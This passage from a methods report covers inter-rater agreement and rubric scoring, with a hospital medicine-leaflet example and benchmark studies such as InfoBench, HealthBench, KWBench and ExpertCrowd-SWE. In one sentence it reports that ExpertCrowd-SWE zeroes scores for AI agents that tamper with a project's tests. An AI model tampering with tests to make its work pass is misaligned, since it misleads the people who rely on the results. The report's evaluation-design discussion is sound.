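A fairer comparison would turn the rating into a Yes/No check, such as whether each leaflet scored at least 3. The pharmacists agree on 90 leaflets by that standard, and kappa is 0.79. The conversion discards the differences between a 3, a 4 and a 5, which the scale was meant to capture. The two kappas still depend on how evenly each criterion divides the leaflets, so the pharmacists would need to publish those proportions too.

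### Averaging over several raters

The average of several raters' scores is usually more reliable than one rater's score, because individual errors partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the gain. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of the average of k raters is

R_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

If one rater has a reliability of 0.40, three raters together have a reliability of 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67, and six have 2.4 / 3, or 0.80. The median correlation between Diederich and colleagues' essay readers was .31. If we take that as the reliability of one reader, it would take nine readers to reach 0.80.

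A paper should therefore state whether its agreement figure describes one rater or an average. Li and colleagues use ICC(A,1) for a single rater and ICC(A,k) for the average of k raters, and the Spearman–Brown formula converts the first exactly into the second. The agreement of 0.957 they report for 12 students on the 0–5 scale seems to describe the average of all 12, in which case the reliability of a single student would be about 0.65. A hospital that plans to have one pharmacist score each leaflet should use the lower figure.

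The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent. Suppose 40% of the variation in each rater's scores comes from the leaflets' organisation, 30% from a misreading of the anchors that all the raters share, and 30% from individual error. The shared misreading makes the raters agree more, so their measured reliability is 0.70 and the formula predicts 0.93 for six of them. But only 53% of the variation in the six raters' average would come from organisation. Adding more raters could not raise that above 57%, though better anchors could.

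Averaging also works badly for hard constraints. If one of three pharmacists notices that the leaflet gives no one to contact, the other two can outvote her even though the contact is missing. Since H3b requires a quotation as evidence, they can settle the disagreement by looking for the passage.

### How often papers report agreement

Researchers who use human raters often don't report how well the raters agree. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites a review by Amidei and colleagues in which only 18% of 135 text-generation papers included an agreement figure. The reported figures were usually below the levels considered acceptable under most guidelines.

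More recent papers also often omit agreement values, especially when people are evaluating a model's output rather than building a dataset. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found this in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, after using a language model to extract the details of 2,667 human annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers described how raters were trained for only 18.7% of the tasks. The true reporting rates may be even lower, because the researchers searched for papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human annotation or evaluation.

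*Order in the Evaluation Court* covers 3,334 text-generation papers from 2020 to 2025 and counts how many checked an LLM judge against people. Of the 433 papers that used both, 254 (59%) explicitly compared their results. The study's headline figure is under 8% because it divides the 254 by all 3,334 papers, including those that had no LLM judge.

Papers that report agreement may use a coefficient that doesn't suit their scale. *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG* (2024) lists 12 papers with ratings from 1 to 5 but only one that used weighted kappa. Five used Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters that counts near misses as full disagreements. Three used Krippendorff's alpha, which can handle ratings if researchers choose a suitable measure of disagreement.

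### What to report for each criterion

A mixed rubric needs separate agreement figures for each criterion, because a single overall figure could hide a check on which raters hardly agree. For a Yes/No check, the most useful figures to publish are the counts of the four verdict pairs (Yes/Yes, Yes/No, No/Yes and No/No), since readers can calculate percent agreement, kappa and AC1 from them. For a graded rating, readers need the number of texts at each score, the share of identical scores, the share within one point, and either a quadratic-weighted kappa or an ICC. With two raters and many texts, the weighted kappa and the ICC are nearly the same.

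The evaluator also has to state the unit on which agreement is measured. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), three people marked errors in generated texts. Their alpha was 0.37 when agreement required marking the same words, but 0.81 for each system's number of factual errors. Raters who agree on which of two models writes better leaflets may still disagree about whether a particular leaflet is good enough to publish.

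Pooling different kinds of text can also inflate agreement. If raters score excellent leaflets together with terrible discharge letters, the difference in quality makes the raters appear to agree, even if they can't rank the leaflets consistently. The hospital should therefore calculate its figures for leaflets alone. Li and colleagues give a similar warning about pooling scores from different benchmarks.

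The pharmacists' report on the two criteria in the worked examples might look like this. They could add a row comparing an LLM judge with a pharmacist whose scores it was not given.

| | H3b, whom to contact | S1, organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Texts and raters | 100 ordinary leaflets, two pharmacists | 100 ordinary leaflets, two pharmacists |
| Verdicts or scores | 90 joint Yes, 2 joint No, 8 split | Each pharmacist gave 17 to 22 leaflets each score |
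| Same verdict or score | 92% | 60%, and 100% within one point |
| Chance-corrected agreement, single rater | Kappa 0.29, AC1 0.91 | Quadratic-weighted kappa 0.89 |
| Extra test | Kappa 0.84 on 100 leaflets, half of them spoiled | None |

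## How reliably human raters apply Yes/No checks and graded ratings

Raters seem to agree most when a criterion concerns something they can point to in the text, whether they answer Yes or No or give a graded rating. Several studies suggest, as evaluators often expect, that people agree more on Yes/No checks than on graded ratings, but most of these studies changed the question along with the answer format.

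### One overall score or many questions

The most direct comparison comes from InfoBench, a test of how well language models follow instructions. Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *INFOBENCH*, split 500 instructions into 2,250 Yes/No questions. One instruction asks for ten hotel reviews of one sentence each, five positive and five negative. Its questions include whether every review is one sentence long and whether the positive and negative reviews are evenly split. A model's score is its requirement-following ratio:

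ratio = Σ r_ij / Σ m_i

Here r_ij is 1 if the reply to instruction i meets requirement j and 0 if it does not, and m_i is the number of requirements in instruction i. If a model's leaflet meets four of five requirements and its appointment letter meets one of two, the ratio is 5/7, or 0.71. This is higher than the average of the two texts' shares (0.8 and 0.5), which is 0.65, because the ratio gives more weight to texts with more requirements.

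To test the method, three experts in language technology judged five models' replies to 50 of the instructions. They gave each reply an overall score from 1 to 5, then answered the Yes/No questions about it. Qin and colleagues converted both sets of judgements into verdicts on which of two models did better, or whether they tied. For the Yes/No questions, the model that met a larger share of the requirements counted as better. The table shows how much the experts agreed on these verdicts, measured by Fleiss' kappa.

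| Instructions | Overall score, 1 to 5 | Yes/No questions |
|---|---|---|
| 25 easy | 0.241 | 0.537 |
| 25 hard | 0.302 | 0.493 |
| All 50 | 0.284 | 0.532 |

The experts agreed much more when they used the Yes/No questions. But the kappas measure agreement on which model did better, not how often the experts gave the same answer to a question. A small difference in scores can also count as a full disagreement. If one expert scores two replies 4 and 4 and another scores them 4 and 3, the first expert has rated them equal and the second has rated one higher.

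Qin and colleagues always had the experts give overall scores first, so that the detailed questions wouldn't influence those scores. But by the time the experts reached the questions, they had already read and judged the replies, and that practice may have raised their agreement.

A more serious problem is that the Yes/No method changed two things at once. To give an overall score, an expert had to weigh all the requirements together, and a 3 could mean either that the reply lacked an important detail or that it contained an error. The Yes/No questions split this judgment into parts and also cut the number of possible answers from five to two. Either change could explain the higher kappa. The researchers could have separated the two effects by asking experts to rate each requirement from 1 to 5, or to give a single Yes/No verdict on the whole reply.

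Kappa rose by 0.30 for the easy instructions, which had 2.7 requirements on average, and by 0.19 for the hard ones, which had 6.3. If the main benefit came from splitting up a complicated task, the hard instructions should have gained more. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because with 25 instructions in each group the difference could be chance.

In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues at Fraunhofer IIS, a German research institute, came closer to isolating the effect of the answer format. They compared several ways of judging the same eight texts, written by four language models. Five people judged ten qualities of each text, such as readability and completeness, by answering "yes", "no" or "I don't know". Another five judged the same qualities on a five-point scale. Both groups ranked GPT-4 first and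 Mistral last.

The experiment by Popp and colleagues suggests that Yes/No answers to broad questions lose information. The researchers estimated that a study would need 160 people giving Yes/No answers to tell the eight texts apart, but only 13 using the five-point scale. At €12 an hour, the cost would be about €1,044 versus €69. These estimates could be far off because they rely on five people per format. Two of the five people who gave Yes/No answers also complained that the format was too coarse and suggested options such as "partly true". The experiment doesn't settle whether the format affects reliability, because the researchers didn't measure how well the raters within each group agreed.

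### When physicians disagree on Yes/No checks

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of chatbot answers to health questions, provides far more data on how people answer individual checks. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 Yes/No judgements by 186 physicians. Each case paired one chatbot answer with one of 34 criteria, and two physicians usually judged it. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

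Since 77% of the verdicts were Yes, two physicians who answered at random in those proportions would have disagreed on about 35% of cases. The real physicians' agreement, corrected for chance, was therefore below 0.4. A Yes/No choice doesn't guarantee agreement, even among experts.

Borgohain and Mariathas used a statistical model to divide the variation in the verdicts among its sources.

| Source | Share of variation |
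|---|---|
| Which physician gave the verdict | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the physician applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The low share for physicians means few were much stricter or more lenient than the rest. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual patterns, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. In a similar group of raters, finding and retraining the harsh ones would therefore do little to reduce disagreement.

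The 81.8% combines disagreement between physicians with real differences between answers that both physicians recognised, because the model has no term for the individual case. The disagreement rate allows a rough estimate of each part. For two raters with the same pass rate, the variation they don't share is half their disagreement rate. Here that is about 0.11, out of a total of 0.77 × 0.23, or 0.18. So the physicians shared about 36% of the variation. The criterion accounts for 16 percentage points of that, leaving about 20 for real differences between answers. By this estimate, about 60 of the 82 percentage points come from disagreement over particular cases.

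The criterion also explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in physicians' disagreement, depending on the statistical model. Across seven groups of criteria, the disagreement rate ranged from 19% to 30%. Wording may still matter. Language models classified about 70% of these criteria as normative, meaning that they call for a value judgement. A set with more criteria like "at most 300 words" might have shown a much larger effect.

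Physicians disagreed most about borderline answers. The disagreement rate was 38.5% for answers that passed less than half the time, compared with 1.9% for those that passed more than 94% of the time. Part of this pattern is automatic, because physicians can't disagree often about an answer when nearly all their verdicts are Yes. To reduce this effect, Borgohain and Mariathas left each case out when they calculated the quality of its answer. Quality then explained 3.0% of the variation in disagreement, down from 8.3%. The borderline effect seems to be real but much smaller than it appears from the raw rates.

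Missing information had a clearer effect than medical uncertainty. For 8,526 of the cases, a separate group of physicians had already labelled the health question by the kind of uncertainty it contained.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases with disagreement | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only true medical uncertainty | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or unclear phrasing | 28.0% | 2.55 |

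An odds ratio of 2.55 means the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as for questions with no uncertainty. Physicians could apparently agree that an answer handled an unsettled medical question well, but they had more trouble agreeing when they didn't know enough about the patient, perhaps because they made different assumptions about the missing details.

The comparison was observational, and nobody added the missing details to see if disagreement fell. Questions with missing context may also have had harder criteria, such as whether the chatbot asked for the right information. Even if missing context caused the whole effect, the labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so adding context would not resolve most disagreements.

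### Which graded qualities raters agree on

Agreement on graded ratings varies widely between qualities. Wang, Makarova and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, collected 141 literature reviews by graduate students writing in English as a second language. Assessors who had taught English scored nine qualities from 1 to 10, with labels only for 1 ("very poor") and 10 ("excellent"). The table gives quadratic-weighted kappas for the three assessors who scored the most reviews (B, C and F).

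| Quality | B and F | B and C | C and F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of sources | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Grammar and sentence structure | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Academic vocabulary | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Flow of ideas | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Logic of structure | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Average agreement across the three pairs was highest for the choice of sources and lowest for the logic of the structure, the quality most like the leaflet's organisation. An assessor can quickly check whether a reference list is short or out of date, but has to reconstruct an argument to decide whether its order makes sense.

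The low kappas partly reflect a narrow spread of scores. Most assessors' scores for a given quality had a standard deviation of about one point. B and F scored the flow of ideas within a point of each other in 75% of the reviews, but their kappa was only 0.09. They gave similar scores but agreed little on which reviews flowed better.

When scores are this close together, even one person's small inconsistencies matter. Assessor B accidentally scored the same review twice, four days apart, and changed four of the nine scores by one point. Assessor F wrote "Decent number of citations" about three reviews and gave them a 6, a 7 and an 8. Two assessors can't reliably agree on one-point differences if each would change a score by a point on another day.

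*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well raters agreed with each other and how consistent each rater was in the same experiment. Eight people rated the similarity of 90 pairs of chatbot replies from 1 to 5, with three people rating each pair. They first rated overall similarity. A day later, they rated form (layout, sentence construction and tone) and meaning separately. Each person also saw three pairs a second time with the replies in the opposite order.

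| Rating | Krippendorff's alpha | Within one point | Same score on a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 0.606 | 84.1% | 18 of 24 |
| Overall | 0.373 | 78.1% | 16 of 24 |
| Meaning | 0.329 | 81.5% | 19 of 24 |

People agreed far more about form than about meaning. Headings and lists are easy to see, but two readers may differ on whether changing an example changes the meaning. But Qiu and colleagues had also edited some of the replies to increase the variation in form, which tends to raise alpha.

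The repeat ratings suggest that carelessness doesn't explain the disagreement about meaning. When people rated a pair again, they gave the same meaning score slightly more often than the same form score, and no score on any rating changed by more than a point. Each person may have had a consistent idea of "the same meaning" that differed from other people's. But the test was small, and some people may have remembered their earlier answers, because a repeated pair could appear after only 12 others.

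The two studies suggest that raters will score the leaflet's "organisation" reliably to the extent that its anchors describe visible features. The anchors in the hospital's rubric are based on which section contains the dose and which contains the warning signs, so a pharmacist can check both without judging how well the text flows overall.

### Checklists and global ratings in clinical examinations

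Medical educators have compared the two formats for decades. In many clinical exams, an assessor watches a student examine an actor or treat a mannequin. The assessor may tick off a checklist of actions, such as washing hands, or give a global rating of the whole performance or a broad part of it.

*A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) pooled results from studies of simulated clinical tasks that used both formats. Agreement between raters was nearly the same, at 0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for global ratings, with over 20 studies for each. Trainees' global ratings were more consistent across tasks, with a reliability of 0.80 compared with 0.69 for checklists. Each task needs its own checklist, while the same global scale can cover many tasks.

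Agreement between raters can depend more on the task than on the rating format. In *Ready to run the wards?*, raters assessed 24 final-year medical students on four activities. The table shows the rank correlation between raters' scores.

| Activity | Checklist | Global rating |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a patient's history | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Physical examination | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Presenting a case | 0.70 | 0.64 |
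| Inserting a cannula into a vein | 0.83 | 0.88 |

Yes/No checks and graded ratings were each more reliable on two activities, but by no more than 0.13. With only 24 students, those differences could easily be chance. In both formats, reliability was over 0.4 higher for inserting a cannula than for history taking. This larger difference makes sense because an assessor can see whether a cannula is in the vein but has to judge whether a question to a patient was adequate.

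Studies of single checklists fit this pattern. *Reliability and Discriminant Validity of a Checklist for Surgical Scrubbing* describes 22 items on washing and putting on a gown and gloves, with an intraclass correlation of 0.99 between raters. Everyone completed the items for the left and right glove, so the researchers had to leave them out when testing how well items separated strong from weak learners. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, by contrast, eight raters watched videos of 22 doctors treating simulated emergencies. Their checklist still required judgement about whether actions were correct and timely, and its intraclass correlations were only 0.30 for correctness and 0.39 for timeliness. A graded scale of clinical competence reached 0.49.

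A "checklist" can also consist of graded ratings. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of heart scans by 45 physicians, the checklist was more reliable than the global rating, but each checklist item used a five-point scale. The result therefore supports splitting the task into parts, but it isn't evidence for using Yes/No answers.

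Medical schools use so many different checklists that comparisons are difficult. Another systematic review, *Reliability and validity of OSCE checklists used to assess the communication skills* (2015), recommends that schools consider adopting a standard instrument for assessing communication skills.

These findings apply only partly to written texts. A clinical assessor may look away just as a student checks the patient's name, whereas a pharmacist can reread the leaflet. Raters checking a text should therefore miss less evidence, but vaguely worded checks will cause the same trouble in both settings.

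*Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) again found higher agreement on narrow criteria. Junior doctors played patients in video consultations with physicians and AI systems, then scored them. Case-specific items, such as whether the physician or AI asked a patient with back pain about fever, used a scale from 0 to 2 with an anchor for each score. The junior doctors also gave global ratings from 1 to 5 on qualities that applied to every consultation.

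Two doctors performed each of ten cases. The table shows the rank correlation (Kendall's tau-b) between their scores' rankings of the physicians and two AI systems.

| Type of score | What the doctors judged | Kendall's tau-b |
|---|---|---|
| Case-specific items | History taking | 0.88 |
| Case-specific items | Warning signs | 0.71 |
| Case-specific items | Decision on how urgently the patient needs care | 0.55 |
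| Global rating | Asking about family history | 0.86 |
| Global rating | Management plan | 0.64 |
| Global rating | Explaining with structure | 0.23 |
| Global rating | Explaining clearly | 0.14 |
| Global rating | Addressing the patient's concerns | −0.06 |

The global ratings for structure and clarity, which resemble the leaflet's S1 and S2, were among the least reliable. But the global rating for family history was more reliable than most of the case-specific scores. It concerns something concrete, and the doctors were able to agree on it even with five possible scores.

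The comparison has several weaknesses. The two doctors scored separate performances of the same case, so some of their disagreement may reflect real differences between the conversations. Each case-specific score was the sum of several items, and sums tend to be more reliable than single ratings like the global score. The doctors also knew when they were talking to a human physician, so a shared expectation about who would do better could have raised their agreement.

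Earlier research on medical trainees found global ratings more valid than case-specific ones. Shah and colleagues suggest that this may not hold for AI systems, which can speak fluently while leaving out essential questions. Their AI system scored 82% for its management plans on the global rating, close to the physicians' 90%, but it scored 67% on the case-specific items for warning signs, compared with 87% for the physicians.

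### Reducing disagreement

Raters with professional experience may still apply different standards. Wang and colleagues' assessors all had experience of teaching English, yet their overall kappas were between 0.25 and 0.41. Before Shah and colleagues' main study, raters scored the same consultations, compared their scores and reconciled the differences, using a manual with definitions and examples. Shah and colleagues didn't report agreement before and after this session, so its effect is unknown. The pharmacists could do the same with ten drafts, then score another ten separately to see whether their agreement has improved.

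Simple checks may need less training. *Bronchiolitis Simulation Module in the Pediatric Preclerkship Educational Exercises (PRECEDE) Curriculum* reports strong agreement on a 19-item checklist among raters with little or no training. Each item had a description and three possible scores: not done, done partly or incorrectly, and done fully. The paper still suggests a short introduction, especially for raters who don't know the case.

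Answering Yes/No checks still takes expertise. Qin and colleagues also paid workers on an online platform to answer InfoBench's Yes/No questions, three workers per question. The workers' majority answer matched the experts' on 90% of the questions for easy instructions and 81% for hard ones.

Pilot rounds improve the rubric as well as the raters. Shah and colleagues had a trained actor try out the cases, then used the trial scores to find items that were ambiguous, redundant or unable to detect important differences. They fixed the rubric before the main study began. The pharmacists should do the same, because if they change an anchor halfway through, the earlier and later scores won't be comparable.

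A badly designed scoring page can cancel the benefit of careful wording. Popp and colleagues' raters could read the definition of each quality by holding the pointer over a small icon, but many never found the definitions or ignored them. Those using the five-point scale also had to scroll back and forth between the text and the questions. Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues redesigned the page in *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, adding an introduction, keeping the text in view and putting the definitions in sections that opened with a click.

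Five new people used the redesigned page. They chose the middle score 33 times, compared with 59 for the original group, and two still had trouble finding the definitions. The intraclass correlation rose from 0.965 to 0.975, but this is weak evidence of better agreement because the difference is tiny, each group had only five people, and the published confidence intervals, which run from −0.18 to 0.26, include neither value. The redesign also changed the labels on the scale, which may explain the drop in middle scores. Showing the leaflet and the anchors side by side is still sensible, since raters can't apply anchors they haven't read.

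HealthBench suggests that raters also need enough context. A pharmacist judging whether the leaflet's warnings are complete should know which patients will receive it and what other medicines they probably take. The instructions must also explain how to use this information. Some of Popp and colleagues' raters had the source text, the question and the model's answer, but couldn't tell whether to judge how well the answer reproduced the source or how well it answered the question.

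Someone has to settle any remaining disagreements that affect a decision. In HealthBench, 94% of cases had exactly two physician raters, so most disagreements were ties. The hospital could ask a third pharmacist to decide or have the first two discuss the passage. This adjudication produces a final verdict but doesn't make the original raters more reliable, so the hospital should calculate agreement from the scores they gave before any discussion.

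### Disagreement worth keeping

Some disagreements between raters contain information that a single final score would hide. For example, a benchmark that keeps only the physicians' majority verdict will count a chatbot's answer as a mistake if it matches the minority view. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping every verdict and reporting results separately for cases where physicians agree and cases where they disagree.

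If two pharmacists rate the leaflet's tone 5 and two rate it 1, the average of 3 doesn't show that they disagree. The split might mean that some readers find the leaflet reassuring while others think it plays down the risks. Patients may disagree in the same way, so the hospital should ask a few of them about the tone before it approves the draft.

For a hard constraint, the hospital needs a final verdict, because it must either print the leaflet or send it back. It can still record that the raters disagreed, in case the check needs rewording.

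A disagreement between raters is worth interpreting only if each rater would score the same way again. HealthBench has no data on this because no physician judged the same case twice. The pharmacists can check their own consistency by rescoring a few leaflets several weeks later, without seeing their earlier scores. If each pharmacist gives roughly the same scores again, they probably hold different views of what makes a good leaflet. If their scores change at random, they need clearer anchors or more practice.

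## Combining checks and ratings into a result

Once every criterion has a score, the pharmacists have to decide which leaflet to print. The usual formulas for combining scores can rank the same two leaflets in opposite orders.

### Two leaflets under three rules

Leaflet A passes all four checks and gets a 3 each for organisation, clarity and tone. Leaflet B gets a 5 for each quality but omits the instruction on urgent help. To simplify the arithmetic, H3a and H3b count here as one check, H3.

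The pharmacists first put checks and ratings on a common scale. A Yes counts as 1 and a No as 0. A rating r becomes (r − 1) / 4, so a 1 turns into 0 and a 5 into 1. (This treats the steps between ratings as equal, which they aren't on the organisation scale.) With half the weight on the checks and half on the ratings, the scores are:

A = 0.5 × 4/4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

B = 0.5 × 3/4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.875

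B scores higher than A, even though it doesn't tell patients what to do if they have a dangerous reaction. Omitting that instruction lowered B's score by 0.125, but its better ratings added 0.25 more than A's did.

Under a gate, a leaflet that fails a required check gets zero. Under a cap, it keeps its score up to a fixed limit. The table shows the results of both rules for A, B and a third leaflet, C, which passes every check but is rated 1 on each of the three qualities.

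| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.50 |
| Gate | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Cap at 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The cap puts B below A but leaves it above C. To rank B below every leaflet that passes the checks, the pharmacists would have to set the cap below 0.50, the lowest score such a leaflet can get. They shouldn't print C either, and they can rule it out by requiring a minimum rating for each quality.

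### When a weighted sum respects a hard constraint

A weighted sum can also enforce a hard constraint if the check has enough weight. The weight it needs depends on whether the hospital wants to stop a faulty leaflet from passing or to rank it below every sound one.

Let the checks have weights w₁ to wₙ, let S be the combined weight of the ratings, and let all the weights sum to 1. A leaflet that fails check k loses wₖ, so it can score at most 1 − wₖ. If the pass mark is T, failing the check always prevents a pass only if

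1 − wₖ < T, or wₖ > 1 − T

With a pass mark of 0.70, a check needs a weight above 0.30 for its failure alone to fail the text. Four checks can't all meet this condition, because their weights would total more than 1.20 and all weights must sum to 1. In general, n checks can all meet it only if the pass mark is above 1 − 1/n, which is 0.75 for four checks and 0.90 for ten.

For ranking, the relevant comparison is between the best leaflet that fails check k and the worst one that passes everything. The worst one earns the full weight of the checks and nothing for its ratings, so it scores 1 − S. It always outranks a leaflet that fails check k only if

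1 − S > 1 − wₖ, or wₖ > S

Each hard check must outweigh all the ratings together. With four equally weighted checks, the ratings therefore get less than a fifth of the total weight, and with ten, less than an eleventh.

| Weight of each check | Weight of all ratings | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.79 |

With the weights in the middle row and a pass mark of 0.90, a leaflet that fails any check can't pass. B scores 0.85 and fails. A passes every check but also fails, because it now needs an average rating of at least 4, and B still ranks above it. Only the weights in the bottom row rank every leaflet that passes all the checks above every leaflet that fails one. Liu and Wang's score also does this, because it gives one point for each hard rule and less than one point for all the principles together.

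In the bottom row, quality has little effect on the score. A leaflet that passes every check scores between 0.84 and 1, so with a pass mark of 0.80 it would pass however badly organised it was. If the hospital averaged these scores over many leaflets to compare two models, a small difference in how often they passed the checks could hide a large difference in clarity.

### Gates, caps and masks in use

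A gate avoids this trade-off, because the weights of the ratings no longer have to be small. Maloo (2026), in *KWBench*, uses one to score language models on 223 professional tasks, such as assessing an offer to buy a company. Each task has five mandatory criteria, five "good-to-have" ones and five "ideal" ones, all with Yes/No answers. If g and i are the shares of good-to-have and ideal criteria that the response meets, then

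score = 0 if any mandatory criterion fails

score = 0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i otherwise

Maloo bases the mandatory criteria on the mistakes a response is likely to contain. In one task, a manager needs an improvement plan for an engineer who has sued a former employer. A conventional plan might ask the engineer to take part in code reviews. If the dispute went to court, the engineer could say that colleagues had refused to cooperate, and the manager couldn't disprove it. One mandatory criterion therefore requires goals the engineer can meet alone. Maloo argues that a single bad goal compromises the whole plan, since the engineer's lawyer needs only one weakness, and that averaging it with four good goals would overstate the plan's worth.

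This reasoning also fits H3, but it fits some of KWBench's own criteria less well. In every task, one mandatory criterion combines several basic facts from the documents, such as stated figures and the people involved, so a response that missed a minor figure could score zero even if its advice was sound.

Gates are common in tests of AI agents. Agents' Last Exam (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of professional computer work, most often combines a gate with a continuous score. For example, when an agent writes instructions for a cutting machine, the accuracy of the finished surface counts only if the tool doesn't collide with anything.

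A benchmark can also use gates for some faults and caps for others. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, scored AI agents on 100 programming tasks. Each task has weighted criteria, and its author can add gates and "blockers", which are required criteria that cap the score. If cᵢ is the score on criterion i, wᵢ is its weight and κ is the cap, then

score = 0 if any gate fails

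score = min(Σ wᵢcᵢ, κ) if a blocker fails but no gate does

score = Σ wᵢcᵢ otherwise

The gates cover acts that a project's maintainer would never accept, such as tampering with the project's tests. A change fails a blocker when it lacks something essential. That failure caps the score, perhaps at 0.60, so the change still gets credit for the parts that work.

These rules had only a small effect on the averages. Of 3,495 runs, failed blockers capped the scores of 7.8%, and failed gates set the scores of 2.3% to zero. Without either rule, the leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, would have scored 3.7 points higher on a 100-point scale, and the ranking of the seven models would have stayed the same. The rules matter more for decisions about single texts, such as whether a hospital should approve a leaflet, because they changed the score of about one run in ten.

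Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, apply a gate that tolerates one small lapse. They train models that answer questions about images, and their rubrics label each criterion as essential or additional. Scores run from 0 to 1, and anything from 0.5 up to but not including 1 counts as partly met. The reward is

reward = m_content × m_format × Σ wₖsₖ

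where sₖ is the score on criterion k and wₖ is its weight. Each m is a mask, a multiplier that is either 0 or 1. The content mask is 0 if the response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. The format mask is 0 if the response gets stuck repeating itself or mixes languages. Under this rule, a leaflet that named three of the five warning signs could keep its score if it met every other essential criterion in full. If it also gave only half the contact details, it would get nothing.

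Before applying the mask, Yu and colleagues stretch the scores within each group of responses to the same prompt. If the scores on a criterion run from 0.9 to 1, all above the threshold for the adjustment, the 0.9 becomes 0.5, which counts as partly met. A response that scores 0.9 on two essential criteria can therefore get zero because other responses scored 1. That may be acceptable in training, where only the comparison within the group matters, but a hospital shouldn't reject a leaflet because the other drafts were better.

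In the experiment with the highest final score, the model averaged 78.2 across 15 benchmarks, up from 73.5 before training. A model that Yu and colleagues trained with a simpler reward on the same data reached 77.4. The two methods differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether the mask helped.

### Negative weights

A rubric can also subtract points for a fault. If the pharmacists subtract p points from every leaflet that contains a brand name, they get the same ranking as if they had added p points to every leaflet without one, because each leaflet's totals under the two methods differ by exactly p. So a penalty, like any other weight, must exceed the total points available from the ratings if every leaflet with the fault is to rank below every leaflet without it.

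Suppose the ratings add up to at most 1 point and a missing urgent-help instruction subtracts 0.6. B has the highest ratings but lacks the instruction, so it scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. It correctly ranks below A, which includes the instruction and scores 0.5. But C, which has the lowest ratings and no faults, scores 0 and wrongly ranks below B. The penalty would have to be above 1 for C to rank above B.

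Penalties do have a practical advantage for prohibitions. A blank page passes H4, so it earns points if H4 has a positive weight but none if H4 carries a penalty. If the pharmacists round negative totals up to zero, however, a leaflet whose faults exactly cancel its merits gets the same score as one with many more faults. Yu and colleagues avoid penalties by allowing only weights of zero or more, and they handle serious faults with the masks.

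### Strict and partial scores side by side

Some evaluators keep the partial score and report a strict one next to it. Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-MultiTurn*, tested 22 model configurations on 209 long conversations in Chinese, using a weighted list of items for each final response. Their two scores are

partial = weight of the items met / weight of all items

strict = 1 if the response meets every item, and 0 otherwise

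The best configuration, GPT-5.5, had a partial score of 77.2% and a strict score of 41.1%. The choice of score can also change the ranking. Hy3 beat Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro by 4.3 points on the partial score but trailed it by 1.1 points on the strict score.

Three of the six kinds of task also have a gate, which sets both scores to zero if the response fails it. In one, the user mentions cat hair on the couch early in the conversation and dozens of turns later asks for flower recommendations. A response that recommends lilies, which are toxic to cats, scores zero even if its other suggestions are good. Ye and colleagues left gates out of tasks that test how many details a model gets right, because a response that missed one detail would score the same as one that missed twenty.

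A large gap between the two scores can arise even if a model has no special difficulty meeting all the constraints together. In *CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025), which used 1,000 programming tasks with about seven constraints each, strong models met over 90% of the constraints but met all the constraints of a task only 39% to 66% of the time. A model that meets each constraint 90% of the time, independently, will meet all seven 48% of the time, so multiplication alone could account for most of the gap. For the same reason, strict scores from rubrics of different lengths aren't comparable.

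### Learning the weights from human grades

Evaluators can also let data set the weights. They ask people to score each criterion and to give an overall grade, then fit a regression, a formula that predicts the grade from the criterion scores. Jain (2025), in *Human-Aligned Long-Form Evaluation (HALF-Eval)*, did this for articles and blog posts. Each text had a checklist with questions such as "Does the content provide a unique perspective?" Although the questions invite a Yes or No, the regression used scores from 1 to 10:

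overall grade = Σ wᵢcᵢ + error

where cᵢ is the score on question i and wᵢ is the weight that the regression learns.

Jain then had a language model fill in the checklists and compared the learned formula with a plain average of the model's scores. The table shows each method's average distance from the human grade on the ten-point scale.

| Texts | Learned formula | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
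| Articles | 1.43 | 1.28 |
| Blog posts | 2.04 | 2.01 |
| Essays | 3.14 | 4.29 |

The formula did slightly worse on the two kinds of text Jain had trained it for. It did better on essays, where it blended the article and blog formulas, but was still off by more than three points. When people filled in the checklists, the best formula was off by only 0.66 points for articles and 0.075 for blog posts. The checklist answers therefore seem to have mattered more than the rule for combining them.

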